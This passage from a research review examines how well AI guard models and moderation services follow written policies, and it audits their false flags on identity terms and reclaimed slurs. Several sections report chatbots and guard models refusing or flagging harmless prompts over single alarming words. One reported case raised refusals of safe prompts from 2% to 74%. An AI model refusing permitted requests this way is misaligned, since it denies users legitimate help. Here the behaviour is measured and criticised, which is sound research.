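Park and colleagues' alternative, CALM, pairs each harmful phrase with a harmless counterpart and compares the prompt with both:

margin = cos(prompt, harmful phrase) − cos(prompt, harmless phrase)

CALM combines the margins for each harm and changes the prompt's numbers only where the harmful side is closer. Like "child" in the CLIP test, the harmless phrase gives an innocent prompt something better to match. On 379 prompts, CALM cut the average rate of unsafe images across the seven harms from 37.8% to 15.9%, as judged by another model. It still depends on a written list, so a prompt that matches none of the listed harms goes through unchanged.

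## Whether guard models follow the wording of their policies, 2025 to 2026

Llama Guard 4 usually gave the same verdict when Song and colleagues changed the policy but kept the image the same. To test whether text guard models also fall back on learned shortcuts, as *SingGuard* warned, researchers have reworded, removed and reordered the written rules and checked whether the verdicts change as they should.

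### Rewording the definition

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks down 20 definitions of hate speech, taken from research papers, platform rules, official documents and chatbots, into 14 elements. Some elements, such as the target, appear in nearly every definition. Others are optional, such as a list of protected characteristics, an exception, or a statement that hate can be implicit. The researchers left examples and references to laws out of their prompts and combined the other elements into definitions that shared as much wording as possible.

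Three small open models, Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5, then classified 3,901 texts from each of three datasets: HateCheck; Learning from the Worst, a collection of deliberately difficult cases; and a set of real social media posts. The table shows each model's macro-F1 score without a definition and with the best of 18 definitions.

| Model | HateCheck | Learning from the Worst | Social media posts |
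|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 84.8 → 80.1 | 72.1 → 74.2 | 75.9 → 74.7 |
| Mistral | 78.6 → 81.7 | 56.1 → 62.2 | 79.1 → 78.2 |
| Flan-T5 | 72.2 → 76.3 | 61.0 → 64.2 | 74.2 → 75.5 |

In three of the nine comparisons, the model did better with no definition than with the best one, even though the best one was picked after seeing the scores, which favours definitions. Llama-3's high score on HateCheck may be misleading, because the researchers suspect that its training data included the test. Phrasing also mattered, since Llama-3 scored 74.2 with the social media dataset's own definition and 70.7 with the team's basic one, which has the same elements.

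Some additions had the effect their wording suggests. Mistral misjudged 34.8% of HateCheck's misleading harmless cases without a definition, and 23.3% with a definition that exempted attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions. With the definition, it also seems to have missed more hate with disguised spelling (29.2%, up from 20.8%), but the published table also lists 29.2% for another category, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

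Llama-3 misjudged 93.75% of the counterspeech cases, such as sentences that quote an anti-gay remark and call the speaker a bigot. Melis and colleagues didn't mention counterspeech in the exception they wrote, so these errors don't show that the model would ignore an explicit exception for it.

A company's private rules make a clearer test because a model can't have learned them beforehand. In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) wrote a 106-line policy for screening prompts before they reach a coding assistant. The policy requires the filter to block passwords, personal data, confidential business information and attempts to manipulate the filter. They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on 927 prompts, giving the model either this policy or one of three substitutes.

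| Text given to the model | Sensitive prompts stopped or held for review | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in prose | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| Same content as structured data | 92.7% | 1.3% |
| One-line instruction to classify | 60.1% | 1.6% |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | 59.2% | 13.8% |

The policy clearly affected the verdicts, and its length alone can't explain the improvement. Its 12 worked examples may account for some of the gain, and the team had refined the text on similar prompts. The rules also didn't work independently. Deleting the definition of manipulation attempts cut the share of sensitive prompts stopped by 46.8 percentage points, but such attempts made up only about 28% of the sensitive prompts in the full dataset. Unless they were much more common in the test set, the deletion also changed verdicts on unrelated prompts.

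Models given the same policy blocked different shares of prompts. Ministral 8B blocked 89.7% of the sensitive prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 86.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B blocked 64.1%, along with 14.7% of the harmless ones. An operator who switches models therefore needs to test the policy again.

### Removing and reordering rules

PolicyGuard's one-line instruction gave the model little information about what to block, so the full policy added what was missing. A policy is harder for a model to follow when it permits something the model has learned to treat as harmful. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) created this conflict by deleting from each policy only the rules that a conversation had broken. The dataset labels these conversations as safe under the remaining rules, so a model that followed those rules should have changed its verdict to safe.

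After a rule was deleted from the policy, Qwen3-4B, a general model, gave a "safe" verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply operators' own rules, did so in only 36%. An "unsafe" verdict could sometimes be defensible if a remaining rule overlapped with the deleted one. But all three systems faced the same overlaps, so these are unlikely to explain the large gap between them.

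When the researchers deleted every rule, all the models mostly defaulted to "safe". DynaGuard apparently needed some policy to flag a conversation, but that policy often didn't need to include the rule the conversation had broken.

Li and colleagues also changed the order of the rules, which should make no difference to the verdict.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Verdicts that stayed the same |
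|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard's accuracy fell by 7.4 points, while GuardReasoner's rose by 6.4. About a third of GuardReasoner's verdicts changed, so its gain doesn't show that it follows policy wording closely. Reasoning made Qwen3-4B more consistent.

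The evidence is too limited to support the researchers' conclusion that specialised training had eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. DynaGuard was the only specialised guard model in both tests, and they compared it with a general model half its size instead of the model it was built from.

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a model not designed to take new rules, on custom policies from DynaBench, a test by DynaGuard's developers. The 8-billion-parameter version kept to its built-in categories and caught only six of 267 violations (2%), while DynaGuard-8B caught 69% and GPT-5.2 caught 75%. Many DynaBench rules concern matters that no safety category covers, such as the use of emojis, so Qwen3Guard's training did not help it apply them.

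Training can change how closely a guard model follows its policy. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3Guard further on 10,939 examples, including identical records of an AI agent's actions paired with different policies. The resulting model, AdaGuard-8B, caught 75% of the DynaBench violations. But DynaGuard and AdaGuard each did best on their own developers' test. DynaGuard-8B was 80.1% accurate on DynaBench and 64.1% on Feng's test, where guessing would score 50%. AdaGuard-8B was 76.8% accurate on DynaBench and 89.5% on Feng's test. A guard model's score on one test is therefore a poor guide to how well it will follow another operator's policy.

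### Finding every broken rule

The tests so far mostly ask for a single verdict, which a model can get right for the wrong reason. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, required a list of every rule that a conversation breaks. Their benchmark pairs each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot with three policies:

- Level 0 has about 16 independent rules. "Decisive" rules are ones the conversation clearly breaks or obeys, and "distractors" concern the same topic but are never triggered.
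- Level 1 adds exceptions and conditional requirements, for a total of about 29 rules.
- Level 2 rewrites the policy in invented terms, so that familiar ideas of harm are little help. It has about 33 rules.

The table shows how often some of the models produced exactly the right list. The researchers gave most models the whole policy at once, but also tried presenting one rule at a time and combining the answers.

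| Model and method | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
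| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, one rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These scores understate how well the models would work as simple safety filters. A conversation breaks about six rules on average, and a model gets credit only if it identifies all of them and no others. To flag a conversation as unsafe, a filter needs to detect only one broken rule.

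Longer policies also make an exact match harder. If a model judges each rule correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* rules right with probability *p*ⁿ. GPT-5.5's scores of 54.0% on 16 rules and 35.3% on 29 rules both correspond to about 96% accuracy per rule, so the extra rules alone could account for its drop from level 0 to level 1. At level 2 the implied accuracy falls to about 94%, which suggests that the invented terms caused more mistakes. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the implied accuracy falls from 94% at level 0 to 87% at level 1, so policy length alone doesn't explain that model's steep drop.

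A more lenient score allows one missed rule and one wrongly added rule for every five broken rules. By this standard, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84.8%, 74.6% and 44.5% of cases at the three levels, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded in 72.0%, 16.5% and 2.1%.

Errors in the benchmark's labels would also lower the scores. Three language models voted on each label, and experts agreed with more than 90% of those they reviewed. If 3% of the labels were wrong, a perfect model would match the full list in about 61% of level 0 cases and 42% of level 1 cases. The researchers did not test people on the task, so it's unclear from the scores how GPT-5.5 compares with a careful human reader.

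### How a resemblance becomes a violation

One of GPT-5.5's mistakes involved a rule that a chatbot must not suggest an AI could earn co-authorship by the amount of text it wrote. A user had asked how much an AI must help to be listed as a co-author. The chatbot replied that some might argue an AI deserves credit if it drafted a large portion of a paper, but that most academic guidelines rule this out because an AI is a tool. GPT-5.5 reported a violation and cited the first half of that answer.

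The correct list for this conversation was rules 1, 4, 5, 8, 11 and 13. GPT-5.5 found five of the six, but missed rule 5 and wrongly added rule 12, which is about co-authorship. It therefore failed the exact match but passed the lenient standard. A safe/unsafe filter would have flagged the conversation either way.

The researchers attribute the error to surface-cue matching. Phrases such as "large portion" and "deserves credit" resemble the rule, but the rule covers only what the chatbot itself suggests, and the chatbot attributed the view to others before rejecting it. Surface-cue matching accounted for 54% of the sampled GPT-5.5 failures on decisive rules. This example is not entirely clear-cut, since a strict reader might say that repeating the argument at all amounts to suggesting it.

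Perspective made a similar mistake when it flagged "No Muslim deserves to die". GPT-5.5 makes such mistakes far less often, but it still has to account for the same kind of words, those that show who holds a view and whether the writer accepts or rejects it.

Small qualifiers also caused errors. One distractor rule banned giving exact deadlines for deleting biometric data. A chatbot had said to delete the data "after the event, perhaps", and GPT-5.5 counted this as an exact deadline. Ignoring a qualifier explained 58% of its sampled failures on distractors. For exceptions, the most common error (43%) was applying an exception when the conversation did not meet its conditions. An operator can't assume that adding "exact" or "only if" to a policy will narrow what the filter flags.

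In the co-authorship case, GPT-5.5's explanation cited the rule and the relevant part of the conversation, and its verdict followed from its reasoning, but it misinterpreted the rule. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that developers should check both whether a guard model's reasoning applies the policy correctly and whether its verdict matches that reasoning. Only the first check would have caught this error.

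### Simpler questions and longer reasoning

Judging one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's level 1 score from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model could evidently apply many of the rules separately but not all together. GPT-5.5 also improved at level 1 but did slightly worse at level 0.

To use this method, an operator would have to work out which exceptions belong to which rule, because Zhang and colleagues gave the model the relevant parts of the policy along with each rule. A policy with 29 rules also needs 29 judgements for each conversation, which is a lot of computation for a service that checks millions of messages. Even with the method, every model was still at 12.1% or below at level 2.

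GPT-5.5 handled complicated policies better when it reasoned more. Its average score across the exact and more lenient standards rose by 5.5 points at level 1 and 14.5 at level 2 when reasoning went from the low setting to the highest, but changed little at level 0.

In contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b performed worse at high reasoning effort. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested it on custom policies in *AdaGuard*, a Capital One paper whose guard model is unrelated to Feng's model of the same name. Its F1 score was 86.7 at low effort, 86.6 at medium and 77.7 at high, while the average time per item rose from 8 to 63 seconds. It also did worse at high effort on all five of their standard safety tests. Operators should therefore measure how extra reasoning affects results on their own policy before using it.

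### Harmless prompts with alarming words

A question about how to kill a frozen computer program is harmless, even though it uses a violent word. In 2024 Röttger and other researchers published XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that look dangerous. They designed it to measure how often chatbots refuse such prompts, and developers now also use it to test guard models.

In 2026, a single word could still change whether a model refused a prompt. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that eight open chat models tended to refuse and replaced one word in each with a less alarming synonym. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had little influence on refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points. Since the meaning stayed the same, the drop must come from the choice of word. But even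 the largest drop probably left many refusals in place, perhaps because of other words or the subject itself.

The researchers also added unrelated words to 20 harmless prompts that one model almost never refused. Ten words they had found most strongly linked to refusal, mainly sexual terms and slurs, raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did. In nearly all the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. This is less mechanical than matching words against a list, because a slur at the end of a prompt can change what the user seems to be asking for.

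Guard models have a milder form of the problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested them on harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of attempts to manipulate a chatbot. As the number of such words rose from one to three, the false positive rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6% for IBM's Granite guard model, from 0% to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard, and from 0% to 2.7% for Llama Guard 4. Each group had only about 113 prompts, so Qwen3Guard's 3.5% is four mistakes.

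ShieldGemma flagged none of these prompts, but this may be because it flags too little in general, as SiftNinja did on HateCheck. In the Capital One tests, its 9-billion-parameter version scored an F1 of 44.1 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, while every other model scored at least 84.

A guard model can also have a high F1 score and still flag many harmless prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports an F1 of 97.9 for its guard model, LR-Guard, on a test for false alarms, but the model wrongly flagged 9.05% of the harmless prompts. The published precision and recall imply that the test had roughly ten harmful prompts for every harmless one, so these errors barely affected the F1 score. In ordinary traffic, harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones.

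Training a model to refuse a narrow category of requests can unintentionally make it refuse many safe ones too. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its refusal rate for such requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, but its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts also rose, from 2% to 74%.

To fix this, they added pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, much as Qwen had paired bombs with cakes. On new pairs, the chatbot then refused 4.2% of the harmless requests, down from 32.9%, and 87.7% of the harmful ones, down from 91.9%. These results concern a chatbot's own refusals, but guard models also learn from examples and could overgeneralise in the same way.

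### When benchmarks apply different policies

A guard model can follow its own policy perfectly and still fail a benchmark built on a different one. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" category can be read as safe or unsafe, and neither reading scored best on every benchmark. Qwen created the category by training classifiers on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, then labelling a text "controversial" when they disagreed. Qwen's report is inconsistent about which proportion made a classifier stricter. In an earlier trial, doubling the share of safe examples changed some borderline verdicts from unsafe to safe. The written categories did not settle these cases, so the verdicts depended on the mix of training examples. The "controversial" label therefore records disagreement between classifiers, which may not match disagreement between people or between operators' policies.

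*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models on cases drawn from more than 150 real policies in eight fields. Llama Guard 4 caught 60.3% of the violations in the set about online communities but only 3.8% of those under the EU's AI Act. Much of this gap may arise because the Act restricts conduct that Llama Guard's categories don't mention. In general, the guard models were more likely to miss violations than to flag harmless cases, the error XSTest was designed to detect.

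Researchers can make benchmarks comparable by relabelling them under a common policy, as *CourtGuard* did for a sample. Some labels changed because requests, such as those about cybersecurity, could serve either an attacker or a defender. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabelled 32,460 items from nine datasets under 15 shared categories. Several language models checked the labels, and people settled disputes.

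Shared labels make it easier to compare guard models, but they don't show whether a model would follow a different policy. A model that had memorised the 15 categories could score well without using the policy in its prompt. Detecting this requires a test that changes the policy, like the one Song and colleagues built for images.

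## Who is wrongly flagged or missed by current moderation systems, 2024 to 2026

A filter can follow its policy most of the time and still misjudge some groups of speakers far more often than others. Tests that only change the policy don't reveal this, but several audits since 2024 have measured it. The audits cover commercial services that return scores for fixed categories and language models that read a written definition. Most of the models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results are a better guide to filters that sites have already installed than to the newest models.

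### What five commercial services flagged and missed

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. The table gives each service's false positive rate followed by its false negative rate, in percent. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus contain mostly implicit hate, and the other two datasets mostly explicit hate.

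| Service | ToxiGen | Social Bias Inference Corpus | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2 / 51.9 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 7.5 / 8.1 |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1 / 35.5 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 58.4 / 1.8 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4 / 63.9 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 20.4 / 28.1 |
| OpenAI moderation | 5.6 / unclear | 9.0 / 53.4 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 17.1 / 25.6 |
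| Perspective | 1.2 / 75.4 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 3.3 / 20.9 |

OpenAI's false negative rate on ToxiGen is unclear. The paper lists it as 33.2%, but the accuracy in the same table row implies about 54%.

On the two implicit hate datasets, every service except Google's missed hate at a higher rate than it wrongly flagged harmless text. On HateXplain, the reverse was true for all five. Perspective's good results on Civil Comments overstate its accuracy, since Jigsaw published that dataset and built Perspective partly on comments from the same platform.

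Thresholds explain some of these errors. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hate in ToxiGen, yet its AUC was 0.83, meaning a random hateful statement scored higher than a random harmless one 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught much more of the hate. On HateXplain, it would also have raised a false positive rate that was already 42.3%, so no single threshold works well for an operator with both kinds of post.

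Google's service instead flagged harmless statements. Of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, 200 of them harmless, it flagged 385, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

### Swapping one word

Error rates by group depend on the labels and on how hard each group's examples are to classify. To avoid this, the team changed only the identity term in each sentence, replacing a word for a minority with one for the corresponding majority. Their 34 word pairs produced 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain.

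Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the majority term. With a gap that size, a harmless sentence that scored 0.30 with "straight" would score 0.54 with "gay", above a threshold of 0.5. The average gap for the broader LGBTQ+ label was only 0.05. Amazon's service raised its scores most for Muslim and Jewish terms, though this effect disappeared in hateful sentences, which already scored high. OpenAI's scores changed least when the terms were swapped.

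Terms for Latino people lowered the score in most of the tests. The researchers suspect that the services' training data contained too little hate aimed at Latino and Asian people. If so, these groups get fewer false flags but less protection. It is unclear from the test how the services treat disability, because the templates had no matching disability terms and HateXplain had very few.

HateXplain itself has a similar imbalance, with 85% of the sentences that contain a neutral word for one of these minorities labeled as hate. A classifier trained on such data could learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of harmful text, for the same reason Jigsaw's first model did in 2017.

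### Which words and what kinds of speech

The team also used Shapley values to estimate how much each word contributed to an error. This method hides different combinations of words and averages each word's effect on the service's score. Words such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" ranked near the top for false positives, and 26 of the top 50 for Google's service were identity terms. In hateful texts that the services missed, words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the score.

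The ranking alone is weak evidence of bias because it covers only errors, so it doesn't show how often the services correctly handled sentences with the same words. The word swaps are stronger evidence because they change nothing else in the sentence.

Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type. Some of the results for false positives were:

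| Type of harmless text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence with an identity term | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Counterspeech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Actually hateful, in the researchers' view | 3% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 13% |

These are shares of each service's mistakes, not error rates. OpenAI's 10% for reclaimed slurs doesn't mean it flagged them more often than Perspective did, because the same number of such mistakes is a larger share for a service that makes fewer mistakes of other kinds. Still, counterspeech caused a noticeable part of the false positives at every service, years after HateCheck drew attention to the problem.

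Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the misses. Another 8% to 15% referred to the target by a paraphrase or an unfamiliar insult. Amazon's service performed worst on these, including slurs it apparently didn't recognise.

A test that looks only at hate speech scores will overlook some wrongful blocks. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) tested one traditional service and four designed for generative AI, and found that they were more likely to wrongly suppress speech about identity than other speech. The services tended to flag text about disability under self-harm or health, and text about religions other than Christianity as violent or hateful. Filters with many categories have more ways to wrongly block text. A disabled novelist, for example, could pass every hate speech check and still have a scene blocked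 as self-harm.

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including Perspective, OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They concluded that the choice of system largely determines whether a text is classified as hate speech. Two sites with identical published rules could therefore treat the same post differently because they use different filters.

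### A definition that depends on the speaker

Reclaimed slurs are hard for any filter to classify because whether they are harmful may depend on who is speaking. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built a dataset called QueerReclaimLex to test how filters handle them. They made templates from 109 tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, then inserted eight slurs, including "queer".

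Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the results, with two people rating each text. Each rated it once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur names and once assuming the author didn't. They considered 15.5% of the texts harmful from an insider and 82.4% from an outsider. When the two ratings of a text differ, a filter that doesn't know who wrote it can't be right in both cases.

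The researchers gave the same written definition of harm to the annotators and to three language models: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. Most of its clauses apply only to outsiders, such as the one against using a slur in a pejorative way. Two apply to everyone, including one against causing someone to reasonably fear injury. The models received one of three prompts:

1. the definition alone
2. the definition and a statement of whether the author was an insider
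3. all of this plus four worked examples with explanations

Many later papers quote the result for 464 texts whose wording suggests that the writer belongs to the group the slur targets, for example by following the slur with "some of us". No model's F1 score exceeded 0.24 on these texts. This figure combines very different kinds of performance. Every published recall value is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so the set probably contains only 15 harmful texts. With so few, even a modest number of false alarms sharply lowers the F1 score.

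The number of harmless texts that a model flagged can be worked out from

false positives = harmful texts caught × (1 − precision) / precision

For example, Llama 2 caught 13 of the 15 harmful texts with a precision of 0.06, so it wrongly flagged about 204 of the other 449 texts (45%). The table uses the same calculation throughout. The percentages are approximate because the original rounds precision.

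| Model | Measure | Definition | Author added | Examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Harmless texts flagged | 60% | 35% | 15–20% |
| GPT-3.5 | Harmful texts caught | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Llama 2 | Harmless texts flagged | 45% | 45% | 15% |
| Llama 2 | Harmful texts caught | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral | Harmless texts flagged | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Mistral | Harmful texts caught | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

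(GPT-3.5 has a range in the last column because its published precision and F1 don't match.)

A written definition alone did not protect these speakers well. Perspective, which received no definition, flagged about 18% of the same harmless texts. Telling Llama 2 that the author was an insider made no visible difference, even though most of the definition then no longer applied. The worked examples helped much more than one would expect from Dorn and colleagues' F1 scores, and with them Llama 2 missed only two more of the harmful texts.

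The examples had a larger downside when the texts came from outsiders. GPT-3.5 caught 80% of the harmful ones when given the author's identity, but only 53% when the prompt also included examples. The examples apparently made it more lenient towards everyone. Llama 2 stayed at about 80%.

The models also reacted to particular slurs regardless of the rest of the sentence. Which slur a text contained explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' ratings, but at least 19% of the variation in the models' ratings when the prompt gave them only the definition. This directly measures surface-cue matching, which decreased but did not disappear as the prompt gave the models more context.

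These false positive rates are probably higher than in everyday use of reclaimed slurs, because the researchers chose tweets that Detoxify, the open classifier trained on Jigsaw's labels, had rated highly toxic. This left out tweets that such a classifier handles well. All three language models are also very old by current standards.

### Disagreement within communities

Members of an affected group often disagree about how to label the data, so recruiting them as annotators may not fully solve the problem. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word. They recruited 21 annotators from the Black, LGBTQ+ and women's communities through groups for AI researchers. The annotators judged whether each slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, and whether they would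 want a filter to report the post if its author belonged to the targeted group and if its author did not.

The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur reclaimed? | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Is it derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Report it if the author is an insider? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
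| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Researchers usually want an alpha of about 0.8. Dorn's annotators agreed much more, scoring 0.80 on a similar scale for texts by insiders. Dorn's annotators had a detailed definition, while Chance and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no training. Dorn's team also removed 88 texts on which two annotators had given opposite answers. A definition may make people more consistent, but the size of any effect is unclear because the two studies used different posts and questions.

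Some of the disagreement came from missing context. Two people read a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways because only one of them connected it with Beyoncé. In interviews, annotators described how their upbringing and native language shaped their reactions. One transgender annotator considered the f-slur mainly for gay men to reclaim, and so didn't use it.

The researchers compared the share of annotators who wanted a post reported with Perspective's identity attack score. For the n-word, the two differed by 0.42 on average when annotators imagined the author was an insider, and by 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. Perspective scored every n-word post at 0.40 or higher. For the b-word, its scores were slightly closer to the judgements about insiders. Perspective had no information about the author, but its scores for the n-word were consistent with assuming the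 author wasn't Black.

Another large gap involved "fag", British slang for a cigarette. Perspective's score for a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. In 2011, a filter in Dudley made a similar mistake with "faggots", a type of British meatball.

The comparison assumes that Perspective's scores are calibrated probabilities. Each slur also had only a handful of annotators, so one person changing their mind could move a share by more than ten percentage points. The gap for the n-word is so large that it is hard to dismiss for these reasons.

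### An audit of guard models on reclaimed slurs

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used the same 300 posts to test possible replacements for Perspective. They paired four moderation systems with general models: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation with GPT-4o, Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3.1, ShieldGemma with Gemma 2, and AllenAI's WildGuard with a small chat model. They converted each system's output into one of two labels, "reclaimed" or "derogatory", and compared it with the annotators' majority vote.

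Accuracy alone is misleading here. About 59% of the posts count as reclaimed, so a system that gave this answer every time would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only after receiving extra definitions. The researchers therefore also used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

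Suppose a model calls 40% of the posts reclaimed and agrees with the annotators on 55% of all the posts. Chance agreement would be 0.59 × 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 0.48, so kappa would be (0.55 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.13. A model that always answers "reclaimed" has a kappa of 0.

Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached 0.04. As a class, moderation systems did no better or worse than general models.

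Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language that Black communities have reclaimed. That may be true, but the labels are too unreliable to establish it. Annotators agreed no better than chance on whether the n-word was reclaimed, so another group might well have produced different majority labels. Even a system that understood the language perfectly would have trouble matching such labels. The systems did best on the b-word, which is also the word annotators agreed on most.

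WildGuard's result doesn't depend on these fine judgements, because it flagged every reclaimed post and nearly all the derogatory ones. AllenAI designed it to judge requests to a chatbot, and the researchers tested it on social media posts, so this isn't a fair test of its intended job. But a site that used it to moderate posts would get about the same results as with a word list containing the three slurs.

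Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, almost always under its hate category. That category covers content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. A friendly greeting between members of a group does neither, so flagging it goes beyond the model's own policy.

### What happened when the policy made an exception

In the most direct test of a written exception, the researchers added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement in the audit.

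In this study F1 measures success at finding *reclaimed* posts, so flagging less automatically tends to raise it. Calling every post reclaimed would have scored 0.74. The average change in ShieldGemma's estimated probability of a violation is more informative:

| Posts | Reclaimed | Derogatory |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| N-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| B-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |

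For the n-word, the exception lowered scores for derogatory posts almost as much as for reclaimed ones, so raising the threshold would have had nearly the same effect. For the b-word, it lowered scores for derogatory posts slightly more than for reclaimed ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop of 0.13 changes the verdict only for posts that originally scored between 0.50 and 0.63, so the gain came from borderline cases.

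Chance and Chang conclude that the clause made ShieldGemma more lenient without improving its ability to tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. This fits the results for the n-word and the b-word. But the overall averages are so far apart that the clause was almost certainly much more selective on the f-word, where it probably lowered the scores of reclaimed posts by around 0.2 and those of derogatory posts by very little. The test used 100 posts for each slur, so it's unclear whether a larger one would show the same difference.

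The researchers also tested longer instructions, which defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and described eight contexts in which people use slurs, on the models that accept a prompt. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but fell for Llama 3.1 and the small chat model. When Llama 3.1 changed its answer, the new answer was usually wrong.

The longer prompt also told the models to assume, as the annotators had, that the author belonged to the community. The shorter prompt did not, so some of the improvement may come from this information about the author rather than from the definitions.

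The models' explanations changed more clearly than their verdicts. With the longer prompt, the explanations repeated its vocabulary, including "camaraderie" and "low opinion", and left out details such as emoji or affectionate tone. The researchers took this as a sign that models restate definitions without applying them. But their method counts words and can't detect negation. An explanation that correctly calls a post derogatory because its slur is "not reclamatory" still contains the policy's word.

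### How far the reclaimed-slur results can be trusted

Converting such different outputs into two labels also created errors. The annotators had chosen between two kinds of reclamation and "neither", and the audit treated "neither" as derogatory. The British post about cigarettes would therefore count as derogatory, although it insults nobody. The opposite error was also possible, because 25 of the posts contain more than one of the three slurs. If a post reclaimed one slur and attacked someone with another, the audit could count a guard model's correct flag as a mistake.

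The paper describes Omni-Moderation inconsistently, in one passage as returning a score for each category and in another as writing a label and an explanation in response to a prompt. A service that only returns scores couldn't follow the added definitions. Until the researchers clarify what they tested, Omni-Moderation's improvement is best left out of the evidence on whether definitions help.

Inan and colleagues trained the first version of Llama Guard to accept new category definitions, so the claim that it can't be steered is also too strong. Chance and Chang tested Llama Guard 3 only with its standard definitions and didn't try adding an exception for reclaimed slurs to its hate category.

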